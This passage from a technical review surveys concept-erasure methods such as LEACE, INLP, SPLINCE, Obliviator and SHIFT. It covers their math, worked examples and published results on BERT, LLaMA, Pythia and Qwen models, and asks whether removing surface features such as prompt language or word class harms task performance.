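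The guarantee covers a probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for three quarters of English prompts and −3 for the rest, while for French prompts it is −1 for three quarters and 3 for the rest. The average is 0 for both languages, but the rule "English if positive" is right 75 percent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about scores that measure ranking. A probe that minimises cross-entropy would still give a constant answer in this example, so a probe that performs at chance is weaker evidence of erasure than it seems.

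Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance, among all edits that consist of multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant. For a feature with two values its formula is

r(x) = x − d · dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Like mean projection, LEACE subtracts a multiple of d. But mean projection sets the multiple by how far the state lies along d, whatever put it there, while LEACE uses all the numbers in the state to make the best linear estimate of the feature's own contribution.

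The general formula, for any number of classes, is r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ). W whitens the states, which means it rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. Q projects onto the directions that are correlated with the feature after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE removed 17 dimensions for the 18 word classes in BERT.

In the invented example, English added (1, 1), French added (−1, −1), and the antonym task added (2, 0). Mean projection projects out the (1, 1) direction, which also removes part of the antonym task's contribution. LEACE subtracts exactly (1, 1) from the English states and (−1, −1) from the French ones, leaving the antonym task's contribution intact.

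LEACE can't remove the language and keep the task if both lie along the same line, because the state's position on that line is the only number it can use to separate them. Belrose and colleagues give a version for that case, oracle LEACE, which also uses the true language label of each state. It subtracts the average state for that language and adds back the average over all states. Experimenters who write their own prompts know the language of each one, so they can often use oracle LEACE.

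All these guarantees hold only for the data used to fit the eraser. According to He and colleagues, the squared difference in averages that remains on new data grows in proportion to d/n, where d is here the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. For a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, the researcher therefore needs to fit the eraser on many more than 4,096 prompts for the erasure to work on new ones.

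### The same feature erased in three ways

A small example shows how much the choice of eraser matters. Let z be a surface feature that is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let n be something else that the model knows, independent of z, with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden state has two numbers:

x1 = z + n and x2 = n

The average state is (1, 0) when z = 1 and (−1, 0) when z = −1, so d = (2, 0). The variances of x1 and x2 are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. The inverse of the covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so dᵀΣ⁻¹x = 2(x1 − x2) and dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 4. LEACE therefore subtracts d · (x1 − x2)/2, which is (x1 − x2, 0). Since x1 − x2 = z, this removes z from the state and maps (x1, x2) to (x2, x2). Both coordinates still contain n, and the mean squared change is 1.

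Mean projection removes everything along d, which is all of x1. This leaves (0, x2), a mean squared change of 2. The extra damage is the loss of the copy of n that x1 contained.

INLP first trains a probe to predict z. The best weights are (1, −1), because x1 − x2 equals z. Projecting out that direction replaces both numbers with their average, n + z/2, which still contains z. If n is normally distributed, a new probe predicts z correctly 69 percent of the time, so INLP also removes the remaining direction, which sets both numbers to zero.

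Now suppose that the task depends only on n, and that a later layer estimates n from the average of the two numbers.

| Eraser | Hidden state | Mean squared change | What the later layer reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (z + n, n) | 0 | n + z/2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 | n |
| Mean projection | (0, n) | 2 | n/2 |
| INLP, one round | (n + z/2, n + z/2) | 0.5 | n + z/2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |

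A crude erasure method makes a feature look more important than it is. Erasing z with LEACE would slightly improve performance, but erasing it with INLP, which is cruder, would make performance collapse, and the researcher might conclude that the model relies heavily on z.

The example is extreme because it has only two dimensions, but the same thing happens in real models. When Belrose and colleagues erased word class from BERT one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of erasure method changed which layer appeared to matter most.

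### Protecting the task with SPLINCE

LEACE keeps the edit small without any information about which directions the task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add this information. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version of the paper), takes a task label y as well as the feature z, and finds the matrix P that changes the centred hidden states least subject to

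P · Cov(x, z) = 0 and P · Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The first condition erases the feature and the other preserves the state's covariance with the task. The solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

where W again whitens the states. The columns of U span the whitened directions that are uncorrelated with z. Those of V span the directions correlated with y, along with every direction unrelated to either label. No solution exists if the two covariances point in the same direction.

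In the example above, SPLINCE gives the same result as LEACE when the task label is n. But if the label is y = n + z/2, which is correlated with z, the hidden state's covariance with y is (1.5, 1), and LEACE reduces it to (1, 1). SPLINCE restores the original covariance by mapping the state to (1.5n, n), with a mean squared change of 1.25. It can't restore the part of y that came from z, so it makes up the lost covariance by amplifying n.

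Whether this helps depends on what uses the edited states. Holstege and colleagues proved that LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE give identical predictions if the researcher trains a new linear classifier on the edited states without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). All three remove the same directions and differ only in how they arrange what is left, and the new weights can compensate for that difference. The later layers of a language model can't compensate because their weights are fixed. A retrained probe may therefore recover the task information after an erasure even though the model can no longer use it.

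When Holstege and colleagues erased gender stereotypes from the last layer of Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE preserved the model's use of factual gender (as in "waitress") better than LEACE did. However, it also made the model rely on factual gender more than before the edit. They also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where the abstraction hypothesis most needs testing, and suggest that a better version would protect the directions the model uses there.

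### Concept scrubbing

An eraser at one layer doesn't stop later attention heads from retrieving the feature from earlier words. Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues developed, applies LEACE at every layer in turn:

1. Run a large sample of text up to the first layer, fit LEACE to the hidden states there and edit them.
2. Compute the next layer's hidden states from the edited ones.
3. Fit a new LEACE eraser to these states, edit them, and continue to the last layer.

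An edit in layer 3 changes the states that arrive at layer 4, so an eraser fitted to layer 4 of the unedited model may leave some of the feature in place.

Scrubbing is only practical with an erasure method that changes the hidden states little. Belrose and colleagues say that applying INLP to several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. LEACE had a different problem in some models. Its projection isn't perpendicular, so it can lengthen the hidden state vectors, and at certain layers they grew until the computation failed. The researchers fixed this by blending LEACE with a perpendicular projection just enough to stop the growth. The blend still erases the feature, because any weighted average of two matrices that each remove the covariance with the feature also removes it.

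They removed word class from seven language models, using erasers fitted on about 4 million tokens that a separate program had tagged. As a control, they removed as many random directions from every layer as they had removed for word class. Erasing with SAL raised the prediction loss more than erasing with LEACE in all seven models, so an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on word class.

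### Differences that an average doesn't show

Linear erasers do not remove a feature if the average hidden state is the same for each of its values. Suppose that one number in the hidden state is −1 or 1 for English prompts and −3 or 3 for French ones, with equal chances. Both languages average 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But a small neural network can recognise French by the distance from 0, and so can the multi-layer perceptrons inside the model. So even if a linear erasure has no effect on performance, the model may have been using the feature in a nonlinear form.

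Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that applying a linear eraser to nonlinear functions of the hidden state, such as squares and products, only protects against linear classifiers that use the same functions. Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution exists, because a network could in principle encrypt a feature, and removing it without other damage would then be about as hard as breaking the encryption. Researchers now pursue a more modest goal. They try to make the whole distribution of hidden states the same for every value of the feature, and test the result with nonlinear probes.

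LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) present in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, stays closest to the linear methods. It learns a perpendicular projection P = UUᵀ onto r dimensions, choosing them so that the two classes look alike after projection. The measure of likeness is the maximum mean discrepancy. To estimate it, one computes the similarity exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) for pairs of edited states and takes

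average similarity within class 1 + average similarity within class 2 − 2 × average similarity between the classes

With unlimited data, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A smaller r erases more of the feature, but also more of everything else. Because the training doesn't explicitly force the averages to match, Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a version that first applies a perpendicular form of LEACE.

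Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small neural networks to transform the states. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends covariance to nonlinear relationships. From n examples the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K is a table of similarities between the edited states, L is a table of similarities between their labels, and H subtracts averages. The HSIC is high if examples with similar labels also have similar states. In each round, a network first learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted feature while keeping the output's HSIC with the original states, and with the task labels if available, high. An eigenvalue calculation then finds functions of the output that carry the wanted information and are uncorrelated with the unwanted feature. These functions become the input to the next round.

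In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham described a simpler design in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. An encoder turns the state x into a code e(x), and a decoder D tries to rebuild x from the code and the feature's true value c. Training minimises

‖x − D(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the feature separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises the code for containing it. The weight λ sets the balance between rebuilding the original state and erasing the feature. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of the feature, the code provably keeps as much of the original information as any independent code could. The proof assumes that everything else in the original state is independent of the feature, and it doesn't show that training will achieve perfect rebuilding and full independence.

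LEOPARD returns an edited state in the original coordinates, so a researcher can put it back into a working language model during an experiment. Obliviator and the October method produce new coordinates that the model's later layers were not trained on. The October method's decoder can convert the new coordinates back into a normal hidden state, but only for a chosen value of the feature. For example, it could turn a French state into an English one, which replaces the language instead of removing it.

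### What nonlinear erasure costs

The usual benchmark is a collection of short biographies. Researchers try to erase gender from a model's representations of these texts while keeping the person's profession, one of 28, decodable. Belrose and colleagues found that erasing gender with LEACE, a linear method, lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier for profession on BERT's last layer only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

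Nonlinear erasure removes more task information than linear erasure does. Simai and colleagues compared the October method with Obliviator at similar levels of remaining gender information. The range of results for Obliviator covers versions with and without access to the profession labels.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, October method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
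| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, 56 percent is roughly what guessing achieves for gender. The Llama row looks best partly because the erasure there is less complete.

Akbari and colleagues measured the loss of profession accuracy at every stage of the erasure. For the same reduction in gender accuracy, erasing gender with Obliviator reduced profession accuracy less on Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B than on BERT, while GPT-2 was about the same as BERT. When profession labels were available, complete erasure on DeepSeek caused only a mild loss. They attribute the differences to more capable models learning better-disentangled representations, in which gender and profession are easier to separate. Every model was given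 the same biographies, so a link between gender and profession in the data can't explain the extra loss on BERT.

If the explanation is right, it supports the abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that removing features irrelevant to the task should destroy little other information. But the newer models also have wider hidden states (2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, against 768 for BERT and GPT-2), which make it easier to erase one feature without damaging others. And the October method preserved far more on the same BERT states, so much of the loss that Akbari and colleagues attributed to BERT's representations came from their eraser. Gender and profession are also both properties of a text's content, so an equivalent experiment for surface features would erase the prompt's language and measure how much task information remains.

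### When the feature and the task are correlated

When a feature is correlated with the task in the data, removing the feature also changes some of the task information, and no better method can avoid this. For example, an additive model's hidden state might have one number for the task, +1 for antonym and −1 for synonym, and another for the language, +1 for English and −1 for French. Half of the prompts are in each language, but 80 percent of the English prompts are antonym tasks and only 20 percent of the French ones are. The task number then averages 0.6 in English and −0.6 in French. To make the averages equal across languages, LEACE has to change the task number as well as set the language number to zero.

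| Prompt | Share of prompts | Task number before | Task number after LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym, English | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Antonym, French | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Synonym, English | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Synonym, French | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

The two common kinds of prompt were 2 apart before the erasure and are now only 0.8 apart, so a little noise will cause a later layer to confuse them. The erasure has also made the task number depend on the language. This number used to be the same for every antonym prompt, but it is now 0.4 for English and 1.6 for French, so anyone who knows the task can read the language from it.

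He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, and they proved that it is unavoidable. Let β be the share of English prompts that are antonyms minus the same share for French prompts, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a linear score depends on the language only through the task, and averages a for antonyms and b for synonyms, its averages for the two languages differ by β(a − b). Linear erasure forces this difference to zero. Unless β is zero, a must equal b, so the score's average doesn't differ between the tasks. An eraser therefore has to destroy the linear task signal or leave the language readable within at least one of the tasks. SPLINCE keeps the task signal by design, so it leaves the language readable. For a perfect nonlinear eraser, the same tradeoff applies to scores of any kind.

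*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) puts a number on the loss. If r(x) contains no information at all about a feature c, then

I(r(x); x) ≤ H(x | c)

The left side is the information that the edited state keeps about the original, and the right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the feature is known. In the example, the task alone carries 1 bit, because antonyms and synonyms are equally common overall. But someone who knows the language can guess the task with 80 percent accuracy, which leaves only 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A perfect erasure can therefore keep at most 0.72 bits, so some of the task information must be lost. To keep the full bit, an eraser would have to leave at least 0.28 bits about the language. LEACE's output in the table keeps the whole task only because the erasure is imperfect. Its four values are all different, so a nonlinear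 reader could recover the language from them completely.

Akbari and colleagues saw this effect when they used Obliviator to erase dialect from tweets while trying to keep the sentiment. Obliviator lost more sentiment information when they distributed the dialects more unevenly between happy and sad tweets. They attribute this to biased estimates of HSIC, but the bound implies a greater loss even with perfect estimates.

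He and colleagues measured both kinds of damage in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted feature was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11 percent of the others. The researchers applied LEACE to the output of an image network and scored classifiers by how often they ranked a positive case above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, but on new images an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.77, compared with 0.87 before the erasure. The linear probe for a collapsed lung fell from 0.91 to 0.73. A nonlinear probe fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, so most of the task information was still there in a form that linear probes couldn't use.

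Subtracting known class averages, which is the same calculation as oracle LEACE, did even worse. A nonlinear attacker given the diagnosis detected the tube better after the subtraction than in the unedited data, by 0.07 to 0.14 depending on the image network.

He and colleagues propose erasing the feature within each task instead. Their version of LEACE computes the covariance with the feature separately for each value of the task and removes both covariances. On the X-rays, this raised the linear probe's score for a collapsed lung to 0.87, with no more conditional leakage than ordinary LEACE. In the antonym example, it would leave the task number at 1 or −1 and set the language number to its average for that task, 0.6 for antonyms and −0.6 for synonyms. An observer could still guess the language from the task, but the hidden state would not improve that guess. The advantage depends on a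 strong correlation between the task and the feature. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated, the improvement in task performance was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Experimenters who write their own prompts can avoid the conflict by using each task equally often in each language, which makes β zero. This is usually impossible with natural text, because word class, topic and vocabulary are correlated with what comes next.

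Even with balance, a probe may still be able to read the language within a single task (conditional leakage). In the interacting version of the invented model, a first number of 7 meant antonym in English and synonym in French. Deleting the language left that number in place, and no probe of any kind could read the language from it across all prompts. But among antonym prompts alone, 7 still meant English and 3 meant French. Probing for the language within each task after the erasure would reveal this.

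## What happens to performance when features are removed

Probes can decode many grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased these properties to find out which ones BERT needs to predict words.

### Word class and phrase boundaries in BERT

BERT is trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Elazar and colleagues gave it a masked test, in which a blank replaces the word BERT has to predict, and an unmasked test, in which the word is visible and BERT mostly has to repeat it. BERT got 57 percent right in the masked test and 94 percent in the unmasked test.

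They used INLP to erase six properties, one at a time, from the hidden state after the last layer. Four describe a word: its coarse part of speech (12 categories), its fine part of speech (45), its grammatical role, such as subject or object (41), and the kind of name it belongs to, if any (19). The other two mark where phrases begin and end.

Any edit can do damage, so the researchers added two controls. One removes the same number of directions but picks them at random. If this does as much damage as the erasure, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The other control gives the property back: the researchers attached a code for the correct label to each edited state and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the loss. If it doesn't, the eraser also removed something else. (Attaching the labels to unedited states raises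 accuracy by 3 or 4 points, so a full recovery means about 97 or 98 percent.)

The table gives their results for the unmasked version. All figures are percentages except the number of directions. In the probe column, the number in brackets is the score from always guessing the most common label.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, labels given back |
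| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine word class | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse word class | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Names | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Erasing coarse word class lowers word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. Random removal lowers it by only 4.5 points, and supplying the word class labels restores the lost accuracy, so coarse word class passes both controls. A probe can detect phrase boundaries accurately, but removing them raises word prediction accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The abstraction hypothesis predicts this for a surface feature that the task doesn't need.

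But this holds only for that layer and that version of the task. In the masked version, erasing the phrase boundaries after the last layer lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, against 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal. Erasing them in the middle layers also lowered performance, most at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends. BERT seems to use phrase boundaries to compute an answer and to make little use of them afterward.

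Elazar and colleagues also compared how well a probe reads each property with how much BERT depends on it, and found a rank correlation close to zero (0.09, from six properties). Other researchers have often repeated this finding, but it is fragile. The raw drop in accuracy depends heavily on how many directions INLP removed, so grammatical role ranks as the most important property even though random removal does nearly as much damage. Ranking the properties by the damage beyond the random control gives a correlation of about 0.6, but six properties are too few to trust either number. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a readable property can be unnecessary, because one clear case is enough to show this.

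### Gentler erasers find smaller effects

INLP removed 264 directions to erase a property with 12 categories, so it must also have removed a lot of unrelated information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the six experiments using mean projection and LEACE. These methods needed only 12 directions for coarse word class, 45 for fine word class and 41 for grammatical role. The table shows word prediction in the unmasked version after each erasure, with the matching random control in brackets.

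| Eraser | Grammatical role | Fine word class | Coarse word class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

Removing coarse word class with LEACE lowers performance by 3.9 points, about an eighth of the 32-point drop in the original study. INLP also failed its random control on two of the three properties, because removing random directions lowered performance more than removing the chosen ones. The gentler methods passed on all three, so the rerun gives better evidence that BERT uses these properties, though its estimates of how much are far lower. Those estimates are still rough, because the measured importance of grammatical role is twice as high with mean projection as with LEACE, and the published figures come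 from a single run.

The same pattern holds in the masked version, where removing coarse word class lowers performance by 23.7 points with INLP and 6.5 with LEACE. The rerun left out phrase boundaries because the original data was no longer available, so the evidence for the clearest example of an unnecessary property still comes only from INLP. Relying on INLP matters less here than it would for a large effect, because INLP tends to exaggerate damage.

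Average accuracy can also obscure differences between types of words. In the original masked experiment, erasing coarse word class lowered accuracy on determiners (words like "the") from 82 to 17 percent and on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent. Accuracy fell less on nouns, from 43 to 34 percent, and on verbs, from 47 to 35 percent. After the erasure, BERT more often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after.

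Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that the gentler erasers also reduced performance mostly on determiners and conjunctions, with almost no effect on nouns and verbs. So an overall loss of 4 points can mean that a model has nearly lost the ability to do one part of its task. A claim that a deletion causes "almost no loss" needs the same breakdown, by language or by type of question.

### The effect depends on the layer

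Elazar and colleagues repeated the erasure at each of BERT's 12 layers and then ran the remaining layers. In the unmasked version, removing coarse word class reduced performance most at layer 11, by 41 points more than random removal did. Removing names also had its largest effect there, a drop of 31 points. In some layers, erasing a property improved word prediction. In the masked version, removing coarse word class had the most effect at layer 3 and its neighbours, and again at layer 12.

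The two versions differ only in whether the word is masked. In both, BERT apparently needs word class at the end, to choose a word of the right kind. When the word is masked, it also seems to need word class early, to interpret the context. Probes don't reveal this difference, because they detect word class with more than 80 percent accuracy at every layer in the unmasked version.

INLP is so crude that the exact layers need confirmation, and the single-layer erasures in *LEACE*, described earlier, only partly confirm them. In that paper, erasing with LEACE had mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, which matches the first study, but erasing with INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The two INLP experiments differ in details such as the number of categories, and it is worrying that such details can move the peak by five layers. Layer 11 is the more credible answer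 because LEACE and the first study agree on it.

A small effect from erasing word class in the middle layers could mean that BERT doesn't need it there or that later layers recover it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse word class at one layer and trained new probes on all the layers after it. In the unmasked version, erasing it from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points, while erasing it from upper layers lowered them by 17 to 46 points. BERT therefore recovers much of what an early erasure removes.

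The masked version showed the opposite trend. After an erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the most common class. One possible reason is that later layers can still derive a word's class from the word itself at an unmasked position, but have only the context at a masked one.

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) found that erasing negation, sentiment or entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT generally had a larger effect in deeper layers. Billa used LEACE to erase each property one layer at a time and measured the fraction by which this reduced the distance between the hidden states of two inputs that differ only in that property. Erasing negation had an effect of 0.032 at layer 3, 0.030 at layer 6, 0.068 at layer 9 and 0.099 at layer 11, while random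 erasures had effects within 0.003 of zero. For sentiment and entailment, the effects were slightly smaller at layer 11 than at layer 9.

This geometric measure shows that more of the difference between "happy" and "not happy" lies along one direction in the deeper layers, but not that BERT depends more on that direction. One of Billa's behavioural checks showed the opposite trend. On a test of whether BERT can tell opposite statements apart, erasing negation lowered accuracy from 59 to 46 percent at layer 6 but raised it on average across the deep layers. Three of the 11 checks failed, one of them because the task was too easy to show any loss, and Billa treats the erasure results only as supporting evidence.

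### Erasing word class from every layer

Concept scrubbing makes it harder for later layers to restore a feature. The table shows the results of scrubbing word class from the seven language models in *LEACE*. The first three columns of figures give the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. To make the models comparable, the last column divides the rise in loss by the difference in loss between the unedited model and a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A value of 1 means that the scrubbed model predicts no better than that baseline.

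| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | Word class erased | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 1.07 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 1.45 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 1.26 |

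Removing word class harms the prediction of ordinary text too much for it to count as a removable surface feature there. The LLaMA models lose about half of what they gain from context, and three of the Pythia models do worse than the baseline that ignores context. Larger models are no more robust, and within the LLaMA family the loss grows with size.

The figures above 1 suggest that some of the damage has a cause other than the loss of word class. A model that had lost only word class would still have information about the topic and the preceding words, and should predict better than a table of token frequencies. The extra damage may occur because the later layers, whose weights are fixed, receive scrubbed states unlike any they received in training. The random control can't rule this out, because a random direction usually carries far less of the variation in the hidden states than a direction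 that separates nouns from verbs. Random directions that carry as much variation would make a fairer comparison.

The researchers measured only next-token prediction, so it is still unknown whether a scrubbed LLaMA could add 7 and 5. To support the abstraction hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that the same erasure ruins performance on a task that depends on the removed feature but leaves performance intact on a task that doesn't.

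Kumon and Yanaka (2025) provide such a contrast for a small model in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained a transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers from scratch on artificial sentences. One version translated English into Japanese, and another turned the sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects ("The child broke a cup on the table"). The test sentences attached them to indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat"). The full models got 47 percent of these translations and 55 percent of the formulas exactly right. The researchers then switched off selected weights and found a subnetwork inside each model that got 91 percent right.

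Scrubbing phrase structure from all layers reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero on both tasks. Scrubbing grammatical roles did the same for the formulas, but not for translation. Accuracy barely fell on word-by-word translation of nouns, verbs and adjectives, which requires no grammar. In the full model, it went from 90.1 percent to 88.8 without phrase structure and to 90.0 without grammatical roles. In the subnetwork, scrubbing phrase structure lowered it by 4 points.

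Kumon and Yanaka ran the original decoder on the scrubbed states for full translations, but for single words they trained a new classifier. The classifier could adapt to the edit, so the single-word task was somewhat less likely to fail. Their check that the erasure worked is also lenient. They report that a linear probe almost never labelled every word of a sentence correctly, but a probe could fail that test and still label most words correctly. Even so, the difference between 4 points and almost total collapse is too large for these problems to explain fully.

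Narrower erasures revealed more about what the network had learnt. If the subnetwork had learnt the general grammatical rule, erasing only the information about modified indirect objects should have destroyed its performance on the test sentences. Accuracy fell only partly, so the subnetwork must also have had another way to get these sentences right. In a harder test, with modified subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"), erasing the information about modified direct objects considerably improved accuracy, because the subnetwork had learnt to predict such phrases after the verb and this had been causing errors.

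### Weakening the language of a prompt

All these experiments removed grammatical information or other properties of meaning. Removing language identity is a better test of the hypothesis, because a maths problem has the same answer in Thai and in English. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran this test on ten open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, GLM and QwQ families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

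They first looked for the directions that carry language. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of 7,500 maths problems, separately for each language. They then split these averages into a part that all languages share and a part that differs, and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the differences. If S is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the edit is

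h′ = h − λ · S Sᵀ h

where λ sets the strength. At λ = 1 the edit removes the whole language component, at λ = 0.4 it removes 40 percent of it, and a negative λ amplifies it. The researchers edited only the tokens of the prompt.

The main test was MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in each of 11 languages, including English, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili. Average accuracy rose in all ten models, by between 0.5 points (Qwen 3 4B, from 79.6 to 80.0 percent) and 3.5 points (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, from 44.7 to 48.2 percent). The models also improved by 1.0 to 5.9 points on commonsense questions in five languages and by 0.5 to 4.0 points on knowledge questions in eight.

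The hypothesis predicts that removing the language should do little harm, but the main results come from only weakening it. Zhao and colleagues searched for the best settings with λ between 0 and 0.4 in the middle layers and between −0.4 and 0 in the higher layers, so they weakened the language component by at most 40 percent and then strengthened it again further up. Suppose the component is 1 for English and −1 for French. At λ = 0.4 these become 0.6 and −0.6, which a probe or a later layer can still tell apart. For any λ below 1 the edit is reversible, so it deletes no information. The gains are evidence that the middle layers work well with a weaker language signal, but not that they work without one.

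The size of the gains is also uncertain. The researchers describe no separate set of problems for choosing λ. If they chose it on the test problems, the best setting could hardly have scored worse than the original model, because the search included λ = 0, which leaves the model unchanged. The smaller gains are also about the size of the noise, since two results for the same unedited model, Qwen 2.5 3B, are 56.4 and 55.8 percent.

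Zhao and colleagues also report no control with random directions. Such a control matters more for a gain in performance than for a loss, because shrinking part of the prompt's representation might help for reasons unrelated to language. Some of the English results raise this possibility. The edit raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on English commonsense questions from 73 to 78 percent, although the projection hardly moved the English hidden states in the model's middle layer. The R1-Distill-Llama model gained 5.6 points on English maths problems, more than its average gain across languages. If the edit worked by removing what separates other languages from English, English should have gained least.

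The experiments that varied the strength of the intervention are more convincing. In three models, accuracy rose as the researchers removed more of the language component from the middle layers, and fell when they amplified it, most steeply in QwQ 32B. A graded effect in both directions is less likely to result from chance or a lucky choice of settings. The random control is still needed to show that the effect is specific to language.

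Another possible explanation is that the edit makes a model reason in English, the language it was trained on most. This seems unlikely in the main results, because the share of responses in the prompt's language stayed roughly the same or rose, as in Qwen 2.5 7B, where it went from 80 to 84 percent. The amplification in the higher layers was presumably meant to keep responses in that language.

The language of the prompt behaves like a surface feature in the middle layers but like part of the task in the last ones. When the researchers removed the language component from the top layers, the models often stopped reasoning and answering in the language of the prompt and fell back on English. For Thai prompts in QwQ 32B, the share of responses in Thai fell from 90 percent to below 40. The damage is to the language of the output, so a model may still reach the right number. This fits the earlier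 finding that changing a few language features in the final layers is enough to change the language of an answer.

### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

The erasers used so far need labelled examples in which the feature and the task vary separately. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, introduces SHIFT, a method for cases where no such examples exist. They test it on the biographies from which other researchers erased gender, but with only two professions. In the training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that uses only gender therefore gets every example right, and the labels give no evidence that this is the wrong solution.

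LEACE would be useless here, because gender and profession are perfectly correlated. SHIFT gets around this by using features learnt from other text, in which men and women have all kinds of jobs. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x as a sum

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

There are many more directions dᵢ than numbers in the hidden state, but training pushes most of the strengths fᵢ to zero for any given input. As a result, each direction tends to stand for something that a person can recognise. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), who use the method in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe its steps:

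1. Train a classifier for profession on the biased data.
2. Find the features that have the most effect on its output.
3. Inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant ones to zero, and retrain the classifier if necessary.

Marks and colleagues found a feature that responds to female-related words in biographies of women, and they deleted it. They kept another that responds to words such as "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). The test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that relies on gender alone gets only half of the professions right.

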